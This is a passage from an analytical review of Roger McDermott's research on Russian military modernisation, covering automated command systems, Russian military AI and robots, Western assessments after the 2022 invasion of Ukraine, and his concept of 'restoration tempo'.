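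They also thought automation would help Russia more than the United States. American planning depends on the judgement of many staff officers, while Russian tactical planning already resembles a flow chart into which the staff enters numbers. A computer could do the calculations faster, test possible plans and suggest improvements.

The strongest objection to this idea is in the study's annex, a translated 2012 post by a Russian military blogger. McDermott and Bartles introduce the blogger as believing that a system built on algorithms is feasible, but the blogger calls it futile and harmful to have a computer work through a tactical commander's options. The blogger argues that military science has no reliable figures for how much a night attack or an extra platoon on the flank improves the odds. The blogger adds that a brigade has 35 minutes to compare its options, each with about 40 parameters,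 and that similar programs at higher headquarters had produced cautious plans that an enemy could easily predict. The blogger wanted people to make the decisions and computers to deliver them faster. McDermott and Bartles do not answer these points, although their case for a Russian advantage depends partly on answering them.

### Advice to NATO

Based on the playbook, McDermott and Bartles thought most Western training was wrong to use the tactics Russia had shown in Crimea, eastern Ukraine and Syria, because Russia would fight a strong opponent differently from a weak one. They expected it to use whole brigades and divisions against NATO, whereas Western analysts had concentrated on battalion tactical groups, the smaller combined units that the General Staff associated with local wars.

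American regulations at the time did not allow army units to train against a specifically Russian opponent. The units trained against a composite of several threats, and few of the people who played the enemy commanders had heard of the Combat Regulations. McDermott and Bartles wanted NATO exercises to reproduce Russian decision-making as well as Russian equipment and tactics. Because the current Combat Regulations are classified, their study can only be a starting point for such training.

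Knowing the regulations would also help only up to a point, because they make a battalion's behaviour fairly predictable but no similar rules exist for a campaign. Gerasimov likes to quote Svechin, the Soviet theorist, on the need to treat each war as a special case. For understanding campaigns, the authors recommend studying Soviet operational thought and dropping Western labels such as "hybrid war", which McDermott had been attacking since 2015.

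### Robots and artificial intelligence

None of the command systems in the 2020 study needs AI to work. V. M. Burenok, a Russian reserve general who specialises in weapons development, distinguished automation from AI in an article that Fink (2021) reviews in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*. By his definition, an automated system follows rules that its designers wrote in advance, while AI can learn, adapt and make decisions from incomplete information in changing situations. Burenok complained that Russian journalists and military writers liked to call even simple programmed devices AI. He thought that command was especially hard to automate because situations in battle do not repeat, and that automation so far only prepared information for the commander.

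McDermott's June 2019 article in *Eurasia Daily Monitor*, "Moscow Pursues Artificial Intelligence for Military Application", is less strict about the difference and covers simulators, robots and AI together. It previews an arms exhibition near Moscow. The examples include Kudesnik, a training simulator for airborne troops, and Mars, a robotic truck for carrying supplies and wounded soldiers, which other Russian reports described as a rocket system. The most combat-oriented example was Marker, an experimental vehicle with two anti-tank missiles and a Kalashnikov rifle. An operator could control it remotely, or it could take its target from the sight of a soldier's weapon. Its developers wanted to reduce the operator's role over time.

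McDermott concluded that Russia had a determined, long-term plan to use AI and robots, driven by its theorists' ideas about future war and by fear of falling behind the United States. He admitted that details were scarce and that he could not tell how much the ministry was spending. The evidence for a plan was therefore better than the evidence for working AI, and most of it came from Russian press reports and official announcements.

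He returned to the subject in *The Rise of Russia's Military Robots* (Allik, Fahey and colleagues, 2021), a study for ICDS that he wrote with four co-authors. The study found that Russian planners had not specified how much autonomy they wanted. The planners expected autonomy to increase gradually and vary by task, since finding a target and firing at it pose different problems. The co-authors warned against dismissing failed prototypes as mere display, because they thought Russia's tolerance of failure was helping it make progress.

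AI is nevertheless a small part of McDermott's work. He usually lists it among other technologies that Russian theorists expect to change war, and he writes far more about command systems, precision weapons and electronic warfare (jamming and otherwise attacking an enemy's radios and radars). The 2019 article and the 2020 study take no position on the risks of AI, such as people losing control of autonomous weapons, though Burenok warned of that danger, saying that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour were taking "a very risky path".

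### The 2022 book

McDermott brought most of these subjects together in *Russia's Path to the High-Tech Battlespace*, which Jamestown published in 2022. He argues that Russia was turning the large force it inherited from the Soviet Union into a smaller, better trained one that depended much more on information. He dates the change to the reforms that followed the war with Georgia, and traces its deeper origins to Russia's small wars of the 1990s and early 2000s, above all in Chechnya. In his account, Russia's leaders had finally recognised that information technology had changed how wars are fought, and they also wanted conventional forces strong enough to reduce their long-term dependence on nuclear weapons.

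The first chapter is the 2021 paper on military thought. The others cover decision-making, networks, Syria, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and drones. Electronic warfare gets by far the most space, about 110 of some 470 pages. AI has a glossary entry but no chapter. Discussing hypersonic missiles, which are very fast and hard to intercept, McDermott suggests that Russia may be moving towards a strategy of destroying emerging threats before they develop.

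He began the book before Russia massed troops around Ukraine in 2021 and finished it after the invasion. In the preface he says that it does not assess the military balance or Russia's overall fighting power, and that the war of 2022 cannot be the only test of the modernisation. The second point is reasonable, since the programme had been running for more than a decade and was still unfinished. But he does not say what result, in Ukraine or elsewhere, would show that the modernisation had failed.

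## After the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

When Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, its leaders reportedly expected to replace the government in Kyiv quickly and meet little resistance. Some American intelligence officials also thought the capital would fall within days. Instead, Russian paratroopers seized Hostomel airport near Kyiv but were isolated there, and a 64-kilometre convoy stalled north of the city for nearly two weeks. The failure cast doubt on a decade of Western writing about Russian modernisation, including McDermott's.

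### Who had overrated the Russian army

*A Brutal Examination* (Dalsjö, Jonsson and Norberg, 2022), published in the journal *Survival* that May, was an early attempt to explain what had gone wrong for Russia. It attributes the failures to wishful thinking in the Kremlin, "overreliance on esoteric doctrine" and endemic corruption. The doctrine was next-generation warfare, the idea that subversion, psychological operations and long-range precision strikes can weaken an enemy so badly that the attacker needs little conventional force. It closely resembles Slipchenko's sixth-generation warfare, which McDermott saw as a major influence on Russian modernisation.

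Dalsjö and colleagues direct this criticism at Russia's generals, who may have believed their own theories too readily. They do not accuse Western analysts of paying too much attention to doctrine, though they count themselves among the many who misjudged the Russian army. They admit that the evidence for the doctrinal explanation is thin.

If they are right about the generals, McDermott was right that Russian officers took these ideas seriously. It was a mistake to infer from this that their troops could carry the ideas out, and McDermott came close to making it in 2021, when he saw Slipchenko's ideas coming to fruition in Syria. In Ukraine, Russia fired more than 1,900 short- and medium-range missiles in the first two months, but up to 60 per cent of some types reportedly failed on a given day. Electronic warfare, the subject of the longest chapter in McDermott's 2022 book, had little effect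 beyond the first week. Many troops lacked secure radios and used mobile phones, although the war in Georgia had exposed the same weakness in 2008.

The army also fought mostly in battalion tactical groups, whereas McDermott and Bartles had expected it to use whole brigades and divisions against a strong opponent. Dalsjö and colleagues suspect that an undermanned brigade could send no more than a battalion group to war. McDermott's paper on the New Look reform had described such brigades a decade earlier, along with the shortage of trained sergeants. His older work on people and units therefore explains the failures of 2022 better than much of his later work on technology.

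Others blamed the specialists directly. O'Brien, in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that experts "grossly overestimated Russian military capabilities" and did so with remarkable certainty. He argues that the resulting pessimism about Ukraine's chances limited the military aid it received before the invasion.

Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, defends the specialists. In her account, politicians and pundits largely ignored the Russian army until it took Crimea and then exaggerated its strength, although specialists warned against this. She cites a 2014 article in which Bartles and McDermott described the Crimean operation as "untested in combat", and a 2015 piece by McDermott on reports of soldiers deserting to avoid fighting in Ukraine. Renz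 is one of these specialists and contributed to McDermott's 2011 volume, so she is not a neutral judge, but the warnings she cites were published.

She also concedes to the critics that after 2014, think tanks published far more on Russian technology than on logistics, command or relations between soldiers and politicians. She explains that morale and leadership are hard to measure, especially in a country that had become almost closed to foreign researchers. McDermott's own interests also moved toward technology. Introducing the project that shared its title with his 2022 book, the Jamestown Foundation said that Washington and NATO were underestimating Russia's high-technology assets.

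Lieutenant Colonel J. Alexander Ippoliti reviewed McDermott's book for the US *Air and Space Power Journal*. According to his review, the book concluded that Russian command and control could handle a limited operation such as Syria but lacked the depth for a large war. Ippoliti thought Russia's struggles in Ukraine proved that its modernisation was as uneven and incomplete as McDermott had argued.

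Ippoliti's main criticism is that neither McDermott nor the Russian theorists he quotes discuss air superiority, the control of the sky that lets an air force operate without serious interference. The theorists treated aircraft mainly as carriers for precision weapons, and McDermott followed them so closely that he repeated their omission. Russia failed to win air superiority over Ukraine, and Ippoliti thinks this helped turn the conflict into a war of attrition.

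### Bartles on how to judge the war

Bartles, a lieutenant colonel, offers another reply to the critics in his foreword to McDermott's book. He wrote it in the first weeks of the war, when commentators who had recently thought the Russian army "ten feet tall" were, in his words, cutting it down to four.

Bartles first questions the evidence. In the foreword, which the Jamestown Foundation also published separately, he points out that a video of an abandoned truck may show a general breakdown in supply or an isolated failure. Most of the available information came from sources friendly to Ukraine. Russian analysts and bloggers, normally talkative, had gone quiet because a law of 4 March 2022 made spreading "fake news" punishable by up to fifteen years in prison.

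He then distinguishes poor planning from poor forces. A government that expects little resistance will probably send too few troops, give them the wrong plan and underestimate the supplies they need, so even a competent army would struggle. Bartles finds the expectation understandable, since Ukrainian leaders had fled in earlier crises and Western aid had recently failed to save the Afghan government. If Moscow had expected serious resistance, he argues, it might have pursued its objectives in order of priority instead of all at once.

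Dalsjö and colleagues support part of this argument. They report that the security service, the FSB, did most of the planning in place of the General Staff, and that Russia apparently had no overall military commander in Ukraine for the first six weeks. But vehicles that broke down for lack of maintenance and pilots who were poor at hitting ground targets would have hurt a better-planned invasion too. Bartles's doubts about stray videos also do not apply to all the losses, because by late April observers had visually confirmed the loss of more than 500 tanks, about a fifth of those in the standing forces of Russia and its allies.

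Bad planning may also be a lasting feature of Russian warfare. *Brass tacks*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, retells General Gennady Troshev's account of how the first Chechen war began in December 1994. Russian leaders expected a small operation to crush an unfriendly government, but local fighters stopped a column near the border and burned or overturned sixteen trucks, and a long war followed. If Russian leaders repeat such an error nearly thirty years later, estimates of the country's military power should allow for it.

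Bartles recommends patience in drawing lessons from the war. The Russian think tank CAST published *The Tanks of August*, a frank study of the Georgian war, two years after the fighting. The American general Donn Starry began his study of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war in 1977, and it led to a new US Army concept in 1981. Historians can wait that long, but governments had to decide sooner which weapons to send to Ukraine.

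He also wants analysts to judge the modernisation by Russian aims and not only by Western ones. The opening campaign fell short even by that standard, because Slipchenko had promised victory from a distance but Russia became stuck in close combat. Bartles's warning against underestimating Russia has held up better. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Russian Military*, which assesses Russian forces as of 2025, argues that even a partly rebuilt army could threaten NATO. Its inability to make large advances against Ukraine's experienced troops does not prove that it would fail elsewhere.

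### Automated command in wartime

In 2020 McDermott and Bartles expected Russia's new command systems to work together well enough between 2025 and 2030. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* (2026) finds that Russia no longer gives priority to a single system linking every sensor, commander and weapon, and now puts more of its effort into smaller programs that solve particular problems at the front.

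Drones are the main reason. Colonel Sergey Ishtuganov, deputy head of Russia's unmanned forces, says unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions. A program called Glaz/Groza turns a drone's video into target data for artillery and other weapons, which cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes. Civilian engineers and volunteers have built many such tools.

The YeSU-TZ, whose troubled trials McDermott and Bartles described, had reportedly entered production by 2018. According to CSIS, it then had unreliable data links, performed poorly under jamming, and was not integrated consistently by units. McDermott and Bartles had expected jamming to be a serious problem for Russian commanders. But they had also been encouraged by official praise for new command equipment at the Kavkaz 2016 exercise, which turned out to be a poor predictor of wartime performance.

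CSIS blames organisation more than technology. Soviet-era state research institutes are good at building missiles but slow at writing software. They still collect users' requirements partly through paper questionnaires, and developers often start work without complete information. McDermott and Bartles had made a similar point about the YeSU-TZ.

Russia is still pursuing wider integration. The defence ministry has spent two decades writing common standards, and in 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its automated command systems. In August 2025 Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced Svod, a system meant to give tactical commanders a shared picture of the battlefield, with field trials due that autumn. Svod may be a new design or a revival of older projects. The forecast made in 2020 could still come true by 2030, but front-line troops' dependence on volunteers'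 software suggests that Russia is well behind.

AI has a limited role in these systems. The Russian military rates its AI for images and sound at six to nine on a nine-step scale of technical readiness, and its AI for language at one to three. Developers adapt foreign models that are free to download, such as Qwen and LLaMA. Under Russian doctrine, AI would also forecast events and recommend options, while commanders would make the decisions. The tools that have progressed most, however, deliver information and targets faster. These tools are closer to what the Russian blogger in the annex to the 2020 study wanted than to the automated comparison of plans that McDermott and Bartles expected to favour Russia.

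The two studies differ partly because of their sources. CSIS read the military journals on which McDermott relies, but also followed more than 150 Telegram channels and groups, where developers discuss faults and fixes almost as they happen. Volunteers' software can reach the front long before an article about it appears in *Voyennaya Mysl*.

### Escalation and Svechin

McDermott has also studied how Russia's top leaders use information. He gave a talk on escalation on 6 February 2025, according to an August 2025 version of the Russia Strategic Initiative's notice. He describes a Russian method for sorting the "military-political situation" into phases from calm to war. The National Defence Management Centre in Moscow combines these assessments for central decision-making.

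The method uses simulations and Bayesian networks, which link possible events by probability and are updated as new evidence arrives. In an invented example, planners put the chance that a neighbour will attack at 10 per cent. They then see the neighbour call up reservists, which they would expect in 60 per cent of cases if an attack were coming and in 15 per cent if not. Their estimate should rise to about 31 per cent.

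Such a calculation depends on honest reports. Dalsjö and colleagues say that intelligence officers eager to please gave the Kremlin a false picture of Ukraine before the invasion, and a model using the officers' reports would have repeated the error. In his talk, McDermott also discusses the risk that too much central control makes the system rigid, and Russian efforts to make it more flexible through digital documents.

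His other recent project is a historical one on Aleksandr Svechin (1878–1938), one of the leading Soviet military theorists. Svechin commanded the 6th Finnish Rifle Regiment in the First World War and later suffered political persecution under Stalin. In *Strategy*, he set out how he thought the Soviet state should provide for its security. Admirers call him the "Soviet Clausewitz", after the Prussian theorist of war. He helped to found operational art, the planning of campaigns that connect individual battles to the aims of a war.

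In 2026 the American publisher McFarland released the first English edition of Svechin's *The Art of Regimental Command*, edited by McDermott. Svechin writes about exhaustion, morale and improvisation at the front, and about the failings of the imperial army. These subjects are different from the networks and missiles covered in McDermott's 2022 book, and closer to the human problems the Russian army had in Ukraine.

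McDermott's *Aleksandr Svechin and the Foundations of Soviet Strategy* (2026) traces how Svechin's ideas developed from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 to the early Soviet debates. Its publisher, East View Press, describes it as the first book in English devoted to Svechin's thought. The press gave autumn 2026 as the publication date and still listed the book as "Coming Soon" on 10 September.

### Restoration tempo

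In his RUSI commentary of 7 September 2026, McDermott asks what happens in the hours and days after a successful attack on a Russian headquarters, targeting system or supply network. Western armed forces have long planned to hit the points that connect such systems, hoping that local failures will spread and paralyse the whole force. In Ukraine, Russian forces have lost headquarters, communications and large amounts of equipment. Their responses were often clumsy and costly, but they repeatedly found substitutes and rerouted supplies without stopping the wider campaign.

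McDermott traces the idea of recoverability (*vosstanavlivaemost*) to a 2010 article by V. M. Burenok, the general who later distinguished automation from AI. Burenok meant the ability of a networked force to keep functioning, or restore its combat capability, after an enemy attack. A network makes a force faster but also dependent on the links between its parts, so an enemy who cuts those links may not need to destroy every radio, drone and gun.

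Restoration tempo is McDermott's measure of how quickly a force recovers. It is the time a damaged military system needs before it can act with purpose again, even if it has not regained its former efficiency.

Suppose a missile destroys a divisional headquarters. Authority passes to an alternate command post, signallers reroute communications, and the staff simplifies its decisions. The new post has less information and works more slowly. If it can send usable orders to the regiments, the division still has a command, even though NATO has correctly recorded its headquarters as destroyed.

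McDermott applies this to a case in which NATO uses scarce missiles, intelligence and electronic warfare to disable a Russian function for 48 hours. The value of the attack depends on what NATO achieves in that time and on how much Russia restores before NATO has finished exploiting the gap. The following figures are only an illustration:

- NATO disables a system that directs artillery at twelve targets an hour. Its ground troops need 30 hours to reach their objective.
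- If the system stays down for the full 48 hours, the troops arrive with 18 hours to spare.
- If Russian units put together a substitute from drones, observers and local guns after 20 hours, the troops spend their last ten hours under fire. A substitute that directs fire at only four targets an hour could still attack 40 targets in that time.

The substitute is a third as productive as the original, but that may be enough to stop the advance. NATO would also have to find it, because the new observers and guns may be in different places and use different communications. A second attack may need new intelligence just to have the same effect as the first.

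Repeated attacks also cost more. To keep the same function out of action for six days, NATO would need three attacks if each worked for 48 hours, but eight if each worked for only 20. Cheap Russian repairs could thus force NATO to use up expensive Western weapons even if every strike hit its target.

McDermott wants NATO to track when and in what form command, targeting and supply resume after an attack. He argues that troops playing the Russian side in exercises should lose some functions, improvise replacements and change their behaviour. At present they may carry on unchanged, or disappear once they reach a set level of losses. He also suggested watching how Russia rehearsed recovery in Tsentr-2026, a large exercise planned for September and October. In *NATO is measuring Russian adaptation the wrong way*, an opinion article for the news site Breaking Defense that same month, he proposed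 reproducibility as another distinct measure of Russian military capability for NATO planning.

The evidence for Russian recovery is mainly what officers have written and said. In 2025 Gennady Vdovenko of the General Staff's academy and G. B. Ryzhov defined the "combat stability" of a command system as its ability to keep working under attack or recover quickly. Vdovenko also wanted officers to study the subject as a separate field. Colonel General Vasiliy Trushin, a deputy chief of the General Staff, spoke that year about preserving combat capability under heavy fire and turning battlefield experience into training.

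None of this shows how fast any unit recovers. McDermott accepts that Russia has not solved the problem, and that American doctrine also aims to restore acceptable performance after heavy damage. He gives no measured restoration time for a Russian headquarters, although four years of war must have produced many cases. Restoration tempo is a good question for intelligence officers, but the Russian army's tempo will not be established until someone collects those cases.

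### Political control

Recovery also requires someone to take charge when a commander is dead or out of contact. RUSI's *Russia’s Selective Adaptation*, which Fabrizio Minniti and Giangiuseppe Pili published in July 2026, gives reasons to think that Russia finds this difficult. They argue that its forces learn new tactics and technology quickly but change their organisation very slowly, because the Kremlin sees independent action by officers as a political threat. Officers gain more from obedience than from initiative, and the Kremlin's control over them slows decisions.

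The shortage of capable sergeants makes this worse. Minniti and Pili say that the lowest-ranking professionally trained leader in the Russian army is a lieutenant, so junior officers have too much to do and pass decisions upwards. Senior officers go closer to the front to keep control, and more of them die there. Subordinates also hide shortages from their superiors, so a new commander may inherit false figures for troops and ammunition.

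Russia announced about 13,000 participants for its Zapad 2025 exercise, after claiming nearly 200,000 for Zapad 2021. According to RUSI, international rules entitle foreign observers to attend only exercises with more than 13,000 participants. This limits what NATO could learn from the kind of observation McDermott recommends.

McDermott accepts that Russian organisation changes slowly, but he thinks crude recovery may still be enough. Minniti and Pili partly agree, arguing that the same political system can absorb heavy losses and keep fighting inefficiently for a long time. The rehearsed manoeuvres that McDermott and Bartles described in 2020 may also help, because a replacement commander can order a familiar attack with little information. Changing the mission is harder for officers whose training and careers discourage initiative. Russian units may therefore recover quickly if the old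 plan still makes sense, but much more slowly if they need a new one.
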